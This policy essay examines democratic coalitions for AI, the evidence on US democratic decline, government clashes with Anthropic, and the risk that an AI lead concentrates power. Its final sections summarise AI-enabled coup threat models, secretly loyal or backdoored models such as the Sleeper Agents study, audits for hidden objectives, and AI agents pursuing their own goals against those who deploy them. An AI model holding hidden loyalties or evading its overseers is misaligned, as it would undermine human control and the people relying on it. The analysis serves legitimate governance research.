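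Chips for Peace still covers only safety, and its commitments concern catastrophic risks. A government could follow every standard, test its models thoroughly, and then use those safe models to monitor the opposition without violating the commitments. The plan relies mainly on the United States keeping its promises to share, having the standing to set rules, and not using its control of chips to bully members over unrelated matters. It depends less on how the United States treats its own citizens. Courts and elections matter mostly as a way of getting the government to regulate itself.

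The membership test doesn't fit any of the three bases. Democracies would form the core, but O'Keefe would let most countries join if they kept the commitments. He doesn't settle whether members must be democracies. He thinks the group might one day need China, particularly if China learned to make its own advanced chips.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more formal version, in which an international agency would certify each country's AI regulation and countries without a certificate couldn't import advanced chips. Taken literally, that rule could affect even the United States, which imports most of its leading chips from Taiwan. But Taiwan would be very reluctant to enforce the rule against the United States, because it depends on American weapons and support to deter a Chinese invasion.

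### How Washington moved from allies to customers

A week before it left office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that used alliance as the test for exports of AI chips and the most advanced models. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the rule sorted every country into one of three groups. A few close allies could buy almost freely, most of the world could buy within limits, and countries under an arms embargo (including China and Russia) couldn't buy the chips at all. The favored group had 18 members besides the United States. All were democracies, but the rule put Poland and Portugal, which are also democracies and NATO members, in the middle group.

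The rule on who could buy American chips provoked a backlash from allies, as CNAS (2025) noted, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May, after four months and before most companies had to comply. A change of government after a normal election was enough to end the policy, which is how democracy should work. But a country that had planned its data centers around the rule had to start again.

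The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 puts more weight on adoption. It calls on the United States to "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world" and to turn its advantage into "an enduring global alliance", while keeping adversaries from free-riding on American innovation. PYMNTS's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech* reported that the plan offered complete packages of American AI to allies that joined "America's AI Alliance". This is a little circular, because countries get the technology by joining the alliance, and joining seems to consist largely of adopting the technology.

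The same day, President Trump signed an executive order on exports. It told the Commerce Department to invite groups of American companies to propose packages of chips, data centers, models and applications, and it made federal loans and guarantees available to help sell them. Each proposal had to name its target countries, which didn't have to be democracies, though the companies still had to obey export controls. According to Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the wider strategy aims to increase the use of American AI abroad while ensuring that allies support American efforts to stay ahead of China.

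Customers would rely on Washington to keep supplying and updating what it had sold them, and not to threaten to stop. The administration also wants the world to use American standards, so it needs the credibility to set them. Under the Action Plan, chatbots should support free speech and have no "ideological bias". The administration presents this as a protection for citizens, but the government would decide what counted as bias in the models it bought, so the protection depends on officials' restraint. Abroad, the plan mainly addresses Chinese influence and adversaries' access to American technology, not the risk of the United States becoming unreliable.

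### Who belongs to Pax Silica

The US government's main AI coalition is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and the other inputs AI needs. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven founding signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January, and India in February. The European Union, Germany and the Netherlands were among those that signed in June. By August there were 25 signatories, counting the EU as one.

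Pax Silica doesn't require its members to be democracies. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the full declaration, which uses some form of the word "trust" six times but doesn't mention democracy, human rights or the rule of law. Members agree to look for reliable suppliers "committed to fair market practices", to protect sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern", and to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, all of which a monarchy can do as well as a republic.

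Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are clearly not democracies, because voters can't remove their hereditary rulers. Singapore holds elections, but the same party has governed since 1959. India is harder to classify. Its elections are competitive, and the ruling party lost its majority in 2024, but V-Dem, a Swedish institute that rates democracies, reclassified it as an electoral autocracy in 2021.

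In November 2026, all four signed another agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, with the United States and five other early members. It proposed five working groups, on subjects such as supply chains and technology security. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found that the declaration left open how governments would carry out their commitments. The State Department had announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times couldn't establish how much of that Congress had approved or the department had spent.

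Being a democracy isn't enough to get a country into Pax Silica, either. Taiwan is a liberal democracy and makes most of the world's advanced chips, but Focus Taiwan (2026) describes it as a "non-signatory participant". This is probably because few of the members recognize it as a state. It has endorsed the declaration's principles in a separate statement with the United States. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, defends the group but lists several complaints about it, including that it isn't binding and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

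A second document, on AI policy, has 35 signatories, including Bahrain, another monarchy. The signatories commit to "pro-growth policies over strict regulations", in the words of MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). This is nearly the reverse of Chips for Peace, whose first requirement for members was to regulate frontier AI.

### The administration's reasons

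Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, explained the approach in January 2026 at the Hudson Institute's Washington event *Pax Silica* (2026). He thinks the United States has to win on innovation, market share and supply chain security. It needs countries with particular abilities to secure its supply chains, whatever their form of government. Singapore, for example, makes about 10 percent of the world's semiconductors and runs some of the most advanced ports. He estimated that the members together had about 76 percent of the world's chip-making capacity.

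On market share, Helberg compared AI to app stores, where the store with the most apps wins. "We want everyone on the American stack", he said, meaning American chips, software and models. He accepted that selling technology abroad can erode an American advantage, but thought the best AI would not win the race if nobody used it.

When the host asked about partners that also did business with China, Helberg rejected a "purity test", saying "you would quickly run out of friends". He meant a test of past dealings with China, not of elections. He said partners would have to meet strict standards on protecting technology, and that Washington would verify their promises. In February G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, announced a framework designed to meet Pax Silica's requirements, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Such safeguards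 can stop chips from reaching China, but they wouldn't stop the government in Abu Dhabi from using the chips to watch its own residents.

Helberg's case is strongest for raw materials, because a coalition would struggle to buy minerals only from liberal democracies and, as he pointed out, minerals are much less sensitive than advanced chips. His case is weaker for the chips themselves. If sensitive technology calls for stricter standards, the countries that receive the best chips should face the strictest ones, and several of the largest planned data centers outside the United States are in the Gulf.

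A reporter asked Helberg whether President Trump's erratic foreign policy was making it harder to recruit allies. Helberg said no, adding that world leaders respected and liked the president and that tariffs were "probably our biggest source of leverage". The growth in membership since then partly supports his answer, and the EU signed even though he had spent part of the event criticizing its regulations. But governments may sign out of fear of tariffs as well as trust in Washington. The declaration commits members to reducing "coercive dependencies", a phrase aimed at China, but the tariffs Helberg cited are a way for the United States to pressure its own partners.

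Helberg has also criticized the main precaution that partners might take, which is digital sovereignty, the effort to control one's own digital technology. According to Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* (2026), he called it "backward and counterproductive" and urged countries to depend on strong partnerships with the United States. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented the EU's signature as a contribution to its technological sovereignty, so Europe and Washington seem to have signed the same text for opposite reasons.

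Pax Silica relies mainly on the United States keeping its promises and showing restraint towards its partners. It depends little on American courts and elections, at least on paper, because the declaration doesn't commit members to any form of government. The declaration also isn't binding, so it contains few promises that Washington could break. Helberg dismissed the possibility that American conduct was driving partners away, and neither he nor the declaration offers partners a remedy if it does.

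### What this leaves for a coalition of democracies

Anyone who wants a coalition of democracies now has to build it around an existing group that includes autocracies. Amodei would require members to reject AI-powered repression. In 2017 the United Arab Emirates arrested Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist whose phone had been targeted with government spyware, and a court later sentenced him to ten years in prison. A coalition that enforced Amodei's condition could hardly admit the UAE unless its government made major changes. But excluding it would mean giving up Gulf money and electricity, and perhaps abandoning data centers already full of American chips.

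Autocratic members also make it harder for the group to respond if American democracy fails. The democracies in Pax Silica could still protest individually, but they couldn't point to any rule the United States had broken. Some other members would oppose adding such a rule because they would be breaking it themselves.

NATO's history suggests that an alliance of democracies can survive having an undemocratic member. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found NATO in 1949 and remained one until 1974, although the treaty's preamble refers to democracy, individual liberty and the rule of law. NATO held together and outlasted the Soviet Union. This is a fair reply to the idea that every partner has to be a democracy, but it is less helpful on the assumption that the United States stays one, because Portugal was a small member and NATO never had to deal with an undemocratic United States.

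The circles in the Hoover plan offer a possible compromise. Washington could buy minerals and sell ordinary AI services through a broad group like Pax Silica, but keep the most powerful models and the military work for a smaller group of liberal democracies. That would preserve most of what Helberg wants from the Gulf. The smaller group would still need its own membership rule, and the United States would have to agree to be bound by it.

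In *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026), Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argues that AI from free societies will carry their values with it, and that countries building on American chips, clouds and models will find it costly to switch for decades. He counts this as a strength of the coalition, although he also warns Washington not to treat its partners as vassals. His claim about values is less certain than his claim about switching costs, since a ministry can use an American model to sort its critics' messages unless the seller prevents it. The switching costs would remain whatever happened to American democracy, so a country that runs its hospitals and tax offices on American AI couldn't leave quickly if a future president used that dependence against it.

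## Evidence on whether the assumption is holding

Countries that build on American AI may find it hard to switch away from it, so they need to know how American democracy is doing and how often damaged democracies recover. According to three well-known ratings, the United States has become less democratic since 2024, but the ratings differ on how much and on whether it still counts as a liberal democracy.

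### The ratings

V-Dem reports the largest decline. It asks experts, typically five or more for each question, to score specific features of a country's politics, such as media censorship or the fairness of officials. A statistical model combines their answers into indices that run from 0 to 1. On the Liberal Democracy index, which covers limits on the executive as well as elections, the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. V-Dem's estimates for 2025 range from 0.51 to 0.62, so measurement error probably doesn't explain the drop. It was by far the country's largest one-year fall in data that go back to 1789. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly scores for all countries involved a bigger fall, the largest of which was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year Germany invaded.

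*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) used these scores to reclassify the United States as an electoral democracy. The country had been a liberal democracy on V-Dem's measure for more than 50 years.

Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) still rates the United States "Free", with 81 points out of 100, down from 84. Its analysts agree on a score from 0 to 4 for each of 25 questions, so losing one point on each of three questions is enough to produce a drop of that size. Freedom House blames the drop on legislative dysfunction, executive dominance, pressure on free expression and weaker safeguards against corruption. The United States has lost 12 points since 2005, more than any other Free country except Nauru and Bulgaria. It lost nine of those points before 2025, so the decline began before President Trump's second term.

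Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, asks several hundred colleagues to rate US democracy from 0 to 100. According to the group's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), the average fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, then recovered to 60 by July 2026. That is close to the experts' recent ratings of Mexico (60) and Poland (63), and well below Britain (83) and Canada (88).

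| Measure | 2024 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democracy index (0–1) | 0.75 | 0.57 (end of 2025) |
| Electoral Democracy index (0–1) | 0.84 | 0.74 (end of 2025) |
| Political rights and civil liberties (0–100) | 84 | 81 (end of 2025) |
| Political scientists' average rating (0–100) | 67 | 60 (July 2026) |

The surveys of political scientists are also frequent enough to show when the decline happened. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) found that most of it happened in the first months of 2025 and that ratings then largely stabilized. The annual indices can't show this timing, and neither covers 2026 yet.

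In July, Bright Line Watch also asked the experts to choose a description of the American system. Only 3% chose free and fair elections with strong checks on those in power, the option closest to a liberal democracy. Another 55% chose free and fair elections with moderate checks, and 41% chose unfair, tilted elections with weak checks. So most of these experts would not call the United States a full liberal democracy, but they disagree about whether it is still an electoral democracy.

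V-Dem's component scores for the United States are more informative than the category it assigns the country, because they show which protections have weakened. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the boundaries between categories arbitrary in a commentary for the *Democracy Report*, since countries on either side of one can be very similar. Nord and colleagues report that the score for Congress's limits on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year, while the score for the courts' limits fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Freedom of expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025. The scores for elections didn't change, partly because V-Dem's experts rate most features of elections only in election years, so the 2025 figures still describe the 2024 vote.

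This pattern poses a problem for the coalition strategies because Congress, the courts and the press would be the main obstacles to a government that wanted to use AI against its critics. Congress's limits on the president weakened the most, and Congress would have to pass the protections Amodei proposes.

### Whether the experts are biased

All three ratings depend on judgment, and the judges may share a bias. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) makes the best-known version of this argument. It looked for global backsliding in facts that need little interpretation, such as whether ruling parties lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists are in jail. Most of these measures showed no global decline in democracy over the previous decade. Ruling parties were losing about as often as they had since the late 1990s, although more journalists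 were in jail. Little and Meng suggested that constant news about democratic decline might have made experts rate countries more harshly, but they accepted that leaders might also have switched to subtler methods that these measures miss.

Several of V-Dem's leading researchers, including Knutsen and Marquardt, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They argued that modern backsliding usually leaves elections in place while an elected leader weakens the courts, the press and civil liberties, so a measure built mainly on elections would miss most of it. They also pointed out that V-Dem's experts answer narrow questions on scales with written definitions, rather than rating "democracy" as a whole, and that the model gives less weight to experts who are out of line with their colleagues. But they conceded that the model probably couldn't correct the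 scores if all of a country's experts became stricter at the same time.

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested for this bias with an experiment on 334 V-Dem experts. Half answered a question about global democracy before rating the trend in their own country, and the other half answered in the opposite order. If pessimism about global democracy affects experts' judgments of their own countries, the first group should have given lower ratings. On a scale where 0 is a substantial decline and 1 a substantial improvement, the first group averaged 0.31 and the second 0.35, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same prompt did make experts more pessimistic about their country's restaurants, lowering the average rating from 0.71 to 0.63.

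The result is reassuring but not decisive. The margin of error for democracy runs from a fall of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, so an effect as large as the one on restaurants is still possible. Also, the experiment tested pessimism about the world, whereas the more obvious worry with American political scientists is that many of them dislike President Trump.

*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* found that, among the experts Bright Line Watch surveys, those who were vocal on Twitter about American democracy were no more pessimistic than the rest. This rules out the idea that a few activists are pulling the average down, but it can't detect a bias that the whole profession shares. Bright Line Watch has some evidence of such a bias. Its experts have a record of predicting more trouble than occurs, so it adjusts their forecasts.

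Partisanship still can't fully explain the experts' ratings. In the July survey, Republicans in the general public gave American democracy an average of 59, almost the same as the experts' 60, while Democrats gave it 50. About a third of each party said that the country had unfair elections and weak checks. Republicans' reasons may have differed from the experts', since only 25% of Republicans thought elections were free of pervasive fraud, compared with 81% of the experts. The experts' average also rose by seven points after April 2025 with the same president in office, which would be unlikely if they were only rating how much they disliked him.

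Little and Meng's argument was about the world up to about 2021, so it doesn't contradict a sharp democratic decline in one country in 2025. They said that backsliding was probably happening somewhere at any given time, and later wrote in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that they wanted to provoke a debate, not settle the question. V-Dem's principal investigators, who accuse the *Democracy Report* of "inflated language" about global trends, still call the American decline "the big story" of the year. There is no serious doubt that American democracy has declined, though it is uncertain by how much.

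### Erosion and resistance

Some of the evidence does not need expert interpretation. Nord and colleagues count 225 executive orders in 2025, including some on foreign aid, and only 49 laws, almost all of them minor. On his first day back in office, President Trump pardoned about 1,500 people convicted over the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol. He dismissed the independent inspectors general who looked for abuses inside at least 17 agencies. He also issued orders against law firms that had represented his opponents.

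The courts have resisted the president more than Congress has. Four federal judges ruled that his orders against law firms violated the Constitution, though the Justice Department appealed. Judges blocked many parts of a March 2025 order that would have required voters to prove their citizenship when registering and restricted voting by mail. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against the president's tariffs.

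Trump called the justices "fools" and "lapdogs" and imposed a new 10% global tariff under a different law. Nord and colleagues describe this as circumventing the court. A more charitable reading is that he accepted the ruling and looked for another legal route, as governments often do when they lose in court. Nord and colleagues also report that the administration has refused to follow some lower court orders, which is much more serious.

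The Supreme Court has also enlarged the president's power. In Trump v. Slaughter, it struck down the protections that kept presidents from dismissing the heads of independent agencies at will. At least three in four experts surveyed by Bright Line Watch called the ruling a threat to democracy. Its supporters reply that voters can hold the executive branch to account only if the president they elect controls it. Either way, the ruling makes it harder to design checks on government AI, because if Congress set up an independent agency to supervise autonomous weapons, a president could probably dismiss its leaders.

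Ordinary Americans have resisted too. On October 18, 2025, about 7 million people joined some 2,700 "No Kings" rallies against what the organizers called an authoritarian agenda. Turnout that large would be unlikely in a country where protesters expect to go to prison. But Nord and colleagues also note that Trump had threatened protesters with "very big force".

### The November 2026 midterms

The midterms were the first national test of whether voters could still check the president. There were reasons for concern beforehand. The Justice Department had asked nearly every state for its voter registration lists and had sued 24 that refused. In January 2026 the FBI searched the election warehouse in Fulton County, Georgia, a center of the president's false claims about the 2020 election. Several states had redrawn their congressional districts mid-decade to help one party. Texas Republicans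 did so first, and California Democrats answered with a map that voters approved.

Even so, 82% of the experts surveyed by Bright Line Watch in July were confident that votes nationwide would be counted as voters intended, and 94% were confident of this in their own state. Both the experts and human forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that anyone would block the certification of results over alleged fraud or foreign interference.

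Democrats then won both houses of Congress. This is good news by the simple test Little and Meng prefer, whether ruling parties lose elections and accept the result. It also counts against the most pessimistic predictions. In early 2025, *The End of US Democracy and the Implications for International Relations*, published by E-International Relations, argued that the country was probably living through the last months of its liberal democracy. It predicted that the president would keep power by controlling the media and intimidating the opposition's donors.

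A ruling party can also lose an election it has tilted in its own favor, so the result doesn't prove the election was fair. In July only 4% of the experts thought district boundaries favored neither party. And the election didn't remove the president, who has often acted without Congress.

The new Congress will probably investigate the administration much more than the last one did, which should raise the score that fell furthest in 2025. But if Congress restrains only presidents of the opposing party, the check disappears whenever one party controls both branches. Many earlier presidents had a Congress controlled by their own party, but the score never fell as far in a single year under any of them.

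### How often countries recover

The best-known figure on recovery is encouraging. Nord and colleagues report that countries have reversed roughly 70% of backsliding episodes in the current global wave. Elections often provided the opportunity, and most reversals came around the end of the first electoral cycle. Independent courts and legislatures, a united opposition and sustained peaceful protest seem to help, and the United States has most of these.

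But a "reversal" can be modest. Benin counts as one, although it is still an electoral autocracy. The figure also includes countries where democracy broke down before the reversal. V-Dem's principal investigators say the start and end dates of such episodes are in many respects arbitrary. A country can also slip back. In Zambia, backsliding began in 2011, a new government restored electoral democracy after the 2021 election, and by 2025 the country was an electoral autocracy again.

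Recovery can also be slow. Poland's backsliding began in 2015 under the Law and Justice party, and voters replaced the government in 2023. Two years later, Poland was still less democratic than it had been in 2015, partly because the old government's changes have been hard to undo. Guatemala, which declined from 2018 to 2022, recovered more fully. It elected an opposition candidate in 2023 and by 2025 was slightly more democratic than it had been in 2017.

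During Trump's first term, the US score on the Liberal Democracy index fell from 0.85 to 0.73. By 2023, almost three years after he left office, it had risen to 0.79, regaining only half of the loss. A country could gain the 12 to 24 month AI lead that Anthropic hopes for, use it and lose it before its institutions had recovered from such a decline.

The 2028 presidential election could make a large difference. In Bright Line Watch's July survey, the experts expected American democracy to score 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins, 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement wins, and 49 if a Republican with his endorsement wins. The risk therefore depends heavily on a few elections, whereas the earlier duration calculation assumed it was spread evenly over the years.

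On average, the experts gave a 24% chance that the country would have free elections and strong checks in 2032, and a 35% chance that its elections would be unfair or meaningless. The experts have a record of pessimism, so the risk should be adjusted downward, but even after a large adjustment it is much higher than most of the coalition plans allow for.

Plattner (2026) is more hopeful. In *Democracy and America at 250*, he points out that hardly any country has kept its system of government for longer, and that the United States recovered from Vietnam and Watergate. He thinks democracy is so much a part of American life that abandoning it is "almost unimaginable", though he also considers the current challenge the greatest since the Civil War. The E-International Relations essay also treats political culture as the ultimate safeguard, but argues that the country's leaders no longer share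 it. Plattner has the better historical evidence, but his argument is mostly about whether Americans will keep their democratic principles, and a country can keep those while its checks on the executive weaken for a decade.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The ratings provide little information about AI, but two disputes in 2026 show how the US government has treated a leading AI company. The first was over military use. Early that year the Defense Department, which already had a contract with Anthropic, demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic accepted most uses but insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. These roughly matched the limits Amodei had proposed for democracies in January.

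Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to give in. He threatened to compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act or to declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage American systems. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that it was a danger.

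Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. Within hours OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

In March Anthropic sued in two courts, because the government had relied on two different laws. A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the president's order and one of the designations. She found that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism, which would violate the First Amendment. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Under the two rulings, the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from its contracts, but other agencies could keep using Claude. Both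 rulings were provisional, so neither settled whether the government had acted lawfully.

The government had a reasonable argument that the elected president and Congress, rather than Anthropic, should set military policy. The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it considered illegal, or in weapons that operated without human involvement. It also didn't want a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. These are good reasons to buy from another company, but much weaker reasons for a designation that could drive away Anthropic's other customers, particularly if OpenAI's contract did contain similar limits.

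The dispute bears mainly on whether Americans can rely on their government not to use AI against them. A promise to stay within the law protects them only as far as the law does, and the law still lets agencies buy and analyze personal data in bulk. Anthropic needed to write the limits it wanted into a contract because Congress hadn't passed them. The dispute doesn't show that the Pentagon used Claude, or planned to use it, to spy on Americans.

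The case also provides evidence on whether courts can stop a bad leader. Anthropic got into court within two weeks and won a partial victory before the end of March, which couldn't happen in China. Still, the other designation stayed in force during the litigation, and a smaller company might have given in before any judge ruled. The case provides little evidence about allies, since Anthropic's exception covered only the surveillance of Americans.

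### The June order that cut off foreign users

The Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026, affected allies directly. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that the department told Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The day before the order, Amodei had asked for a federal power to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions. The department instead used its existing export-control powers, which had no such protection.

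The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's employees. This fits American export law, which generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic couldn't easily separate its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. It restored them on July 1, after 19 days.

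According to Anthropic, the government was worried about a possible "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" of Fable 5, a trick that got around the model's safeguards for some requests. The company replied that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what the trick made possible. If that is right, the order did little to make the world safer. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and a government that suspects a model could help people attack computer systems can't always wait for proof.

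In *Locked Down*, Leicht calls the order an overreaction by an administration that felt excluded from the company's decisions, but he considers such moves "neither Machiavellian nor malicious" and thinks the security concerns are real. Officials relented after long negotiations in which Anthropic demonstrated the separate programs, called classifiers, that screened requests and made Fable refuse dangerous ones. That is roughly how a responsible regulator should behave, although one would normally work from published rules and examine a model before its release.

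Good intentions made little practical difference to users in allied countries. Fudan University describes an order that applied to foreign nationals in general and mentions no exemption for allies. A British hospital or a Japanese manufacturer that had built its work around Fable 5 lost it along with everyone else, and had to fall back on an older or rival model. The risk is greater with models than with chips, because a data center full of Nvidia chips keeps running if Washington blocks further sales, but Anthropic can take just an afternoon to switch off a model it hosts.

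The episode therefore bears most directly on the promise to share AI with allies. It is weaker evidence about coercion, because the government wasn't trying to extract anything from another country, though a future president could use the same power to do so. It isn't evidence of democratic backsliding, because a healthy liberal democracy could have issued the same order, and the department had few other legal options because Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI.

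It also affects American standing to set rules for other countries. Leicht notes that the administration refused to publish its framework for access to frontier models, so allies can't read the rules they depend on. He expects restrictions to start out harsh and soften after complaints, but not disappear. Officials also asked OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 models for a while, and Leicht thinks no sensible developer will now release a frontier model without consulting Washington. If he is right, allied customers will have to wait for American officials to approve each new model.

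## Whether a decisive AI lead would weaken democracy in the country that holds it

The courts, protesters and voters who resisted the president in 2025 and 2026 faced a government that needs millions of people to carry out its orders. The coalition strategies would give that government much more powerful AI, and they mostly assume that its institutions would keep working as before. But if AI takes over enough of the work soldiers and officials do now, the lead itself could weaken American democracy.

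### Why rulers have needed other people

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out, and that he had not done so. Other soldiers moved slowly. Within about two and a half hours, 190 lawmakers had reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it partly credited this outcome to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who held back.

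South Korea's constitution requires a president to lift martial law if the National Assembly votes for it. That limit worked because the soldiers and police President Yoon sent to the Assembly did not try very hard to keep lawmakers out. Most limits on a ruler likewise depend on how the people under him respond to his orders. If AI replaces the people who could refuse, stall or call a reporter, these limits lose what made them effective, even if the law does not change.

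In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher lists more than two dozen informal limits that depend on people, and refusing orders is only one of them. For example, would-be tyrants tend to have second-rate staff, because they choose people for loyalty and the ablest often won't serve them. AI would give them capable help. Term limits also depend on events moving at a human pace. If AI made society change ten times as fast, a four-year presidency would contain as much change as 40 years do now. Fisher argues that lawmakers wrote today's laws with these informal limits in place, so the same laws may protect people less if the limits disappear.

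People also carry out bad orders. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* describes a Florida program in which police repeatedly visited residents whom an algorithm had flagged as likely criminals, and fined them for things like overgrown grass. A former officer told the Tampa Bay Times that the policy was to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue". Enough officers went along to keep the program running until a lawsuit ended it in 2024. Human staff can be a useful check even when most of them obey, because any one of them can tell the public.

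AI systems may be less obedient than the argument assumes. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure, because rulers control subordinates partly through fear, and nobody can jail an AI agent. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) likewise argues that AI agents might have goals of their own and come into conflict with the leaders who deploy them. Such disobedience would hurt a dictator, but it offers a democracy little reassurance, because an AI that ignored a president's threats might also ignore a judge's orders.

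### Coups that need few accomplices

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) made the fullest version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. They identify three risk factors:

- **Loyalty to one leader.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the person at the top.
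- **Secret loyalty.** The people who build an AI system could train it to pass its tests and serve them later. If the army and several agencies all bought AI from the same developer, they could all have the same hidden problem.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government could have AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons research, possibly before outsiders knew it existed.

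Davidson and colleagues think this could happen even in established democracies, where coups have been very rare. They are rare partly because plotters need many people to join them, and each of those people expects the others to refuse. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups, found that soldiers tend to side with whoever they think will win. In an established democracy, they expect the plotters to lose. Coordination among identical AI systems would not depend on guesses about what the others will do.

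These arguments are untested, because nobody has yet put AI in charge of an army, and replacing soldiers would take large numbers of robots as well as good software. But there is some experimental evidence about hidden loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a model with a concealed goal. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the goal, while the team that could only ask the model questions did not. So inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding a hidden loyalty if they get that kind of access, but a secret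 project would be the least likely to grant it.

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a leading country or company might make a temporary advantage permanent by filing patents on an enormous scale or by shaping regulation in its own favor. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) describes how a well-meant reform could be abused. An agency that adopts AI may write down its rules and standards of review so that others can check its decisions, but the same documents would show a later administration exactly what will pass review. That administration could, for example, change the criteria for tax audits so that most audits fall on its critics while each one still satisfies the written rules.

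### What the race adds

Fisher thinks competition with a dictatorship would push a free country to concentrate power. A free society spreads its computing power across its people's needs, including business and medical research, while a dictator could devote nearly all of his country's computing power to weapons. To keep up, the free society would have to pool its computing power for defense, and a few leaders would then control it. This pressure is weak while the United States has far more computing power than China, but it would grow if China caught up.

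The same competition makes it hard to keep people in the chain of command. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will see AI as faster and perhaps cheaper than human operators, and that holding back will look irresponsible. Ordinary procurement decisions would then leave too few people controlling the weapons, as Amodei worries. The paper suggests, oddly but sensibly, that each country should insist on its adversaries keeping humans in control. Americans benefited from an adversary's human judgment in 1983, when Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm and did not report it as an attack.

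Competition could also lead companies to remove an AI system's own objections. In a short story in *Liberty by Design*, a general complains that the military's AI keeps refusing orders it considers unethical. The company needs the contract, so the few employees with enough access train the AI to stop refusing, and nobody else finds out. The Pentagon made a milder version of this complaint in its dispute with Anthropic.

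Finally, a race lets a government accuse its critics of helping the enemy. According to the Stimson Center, the race with China is already the main argument against federal safeguards on AI. In 1949, during the nuclear race, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. His opposition was among the charges against him when the government revoked his security clearance in 1954. The government voided that decision in 2022.

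### How American limits have fared in past emergencies

Harold Lasswell, an American political scientist, warned in *The Garrison State* (1941) that constant danger from abroad could leave modern countries under the rule of specialists in violence. Aaron Friedberg, in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), argued that the United States avoided this throughout the Cold War largely because Americans distrusted central power. They resisted high taxes, universal military training and state-run industry, so the government bought its weapons mostly from private companies. Friedberg thinks this restraint helped the United States win the Cold War.

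The record on civil liberties is worse, although the country later restored many of the limits it had broken.

| Emergency | What the government did | How the limit returned | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil War | Lincoln suspended the right to challenge detention in court (1861) | The Supreme Court barred military trials of civilians where ordinary courts were open (1866) | 5 |
| First World War | Congress made disloyal speech a crime (1918) | Congress repealed the law after the war | Under 3 |
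| Second World War | The army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes (1942) | The government ended the mass exclusion (1945) | 3 |
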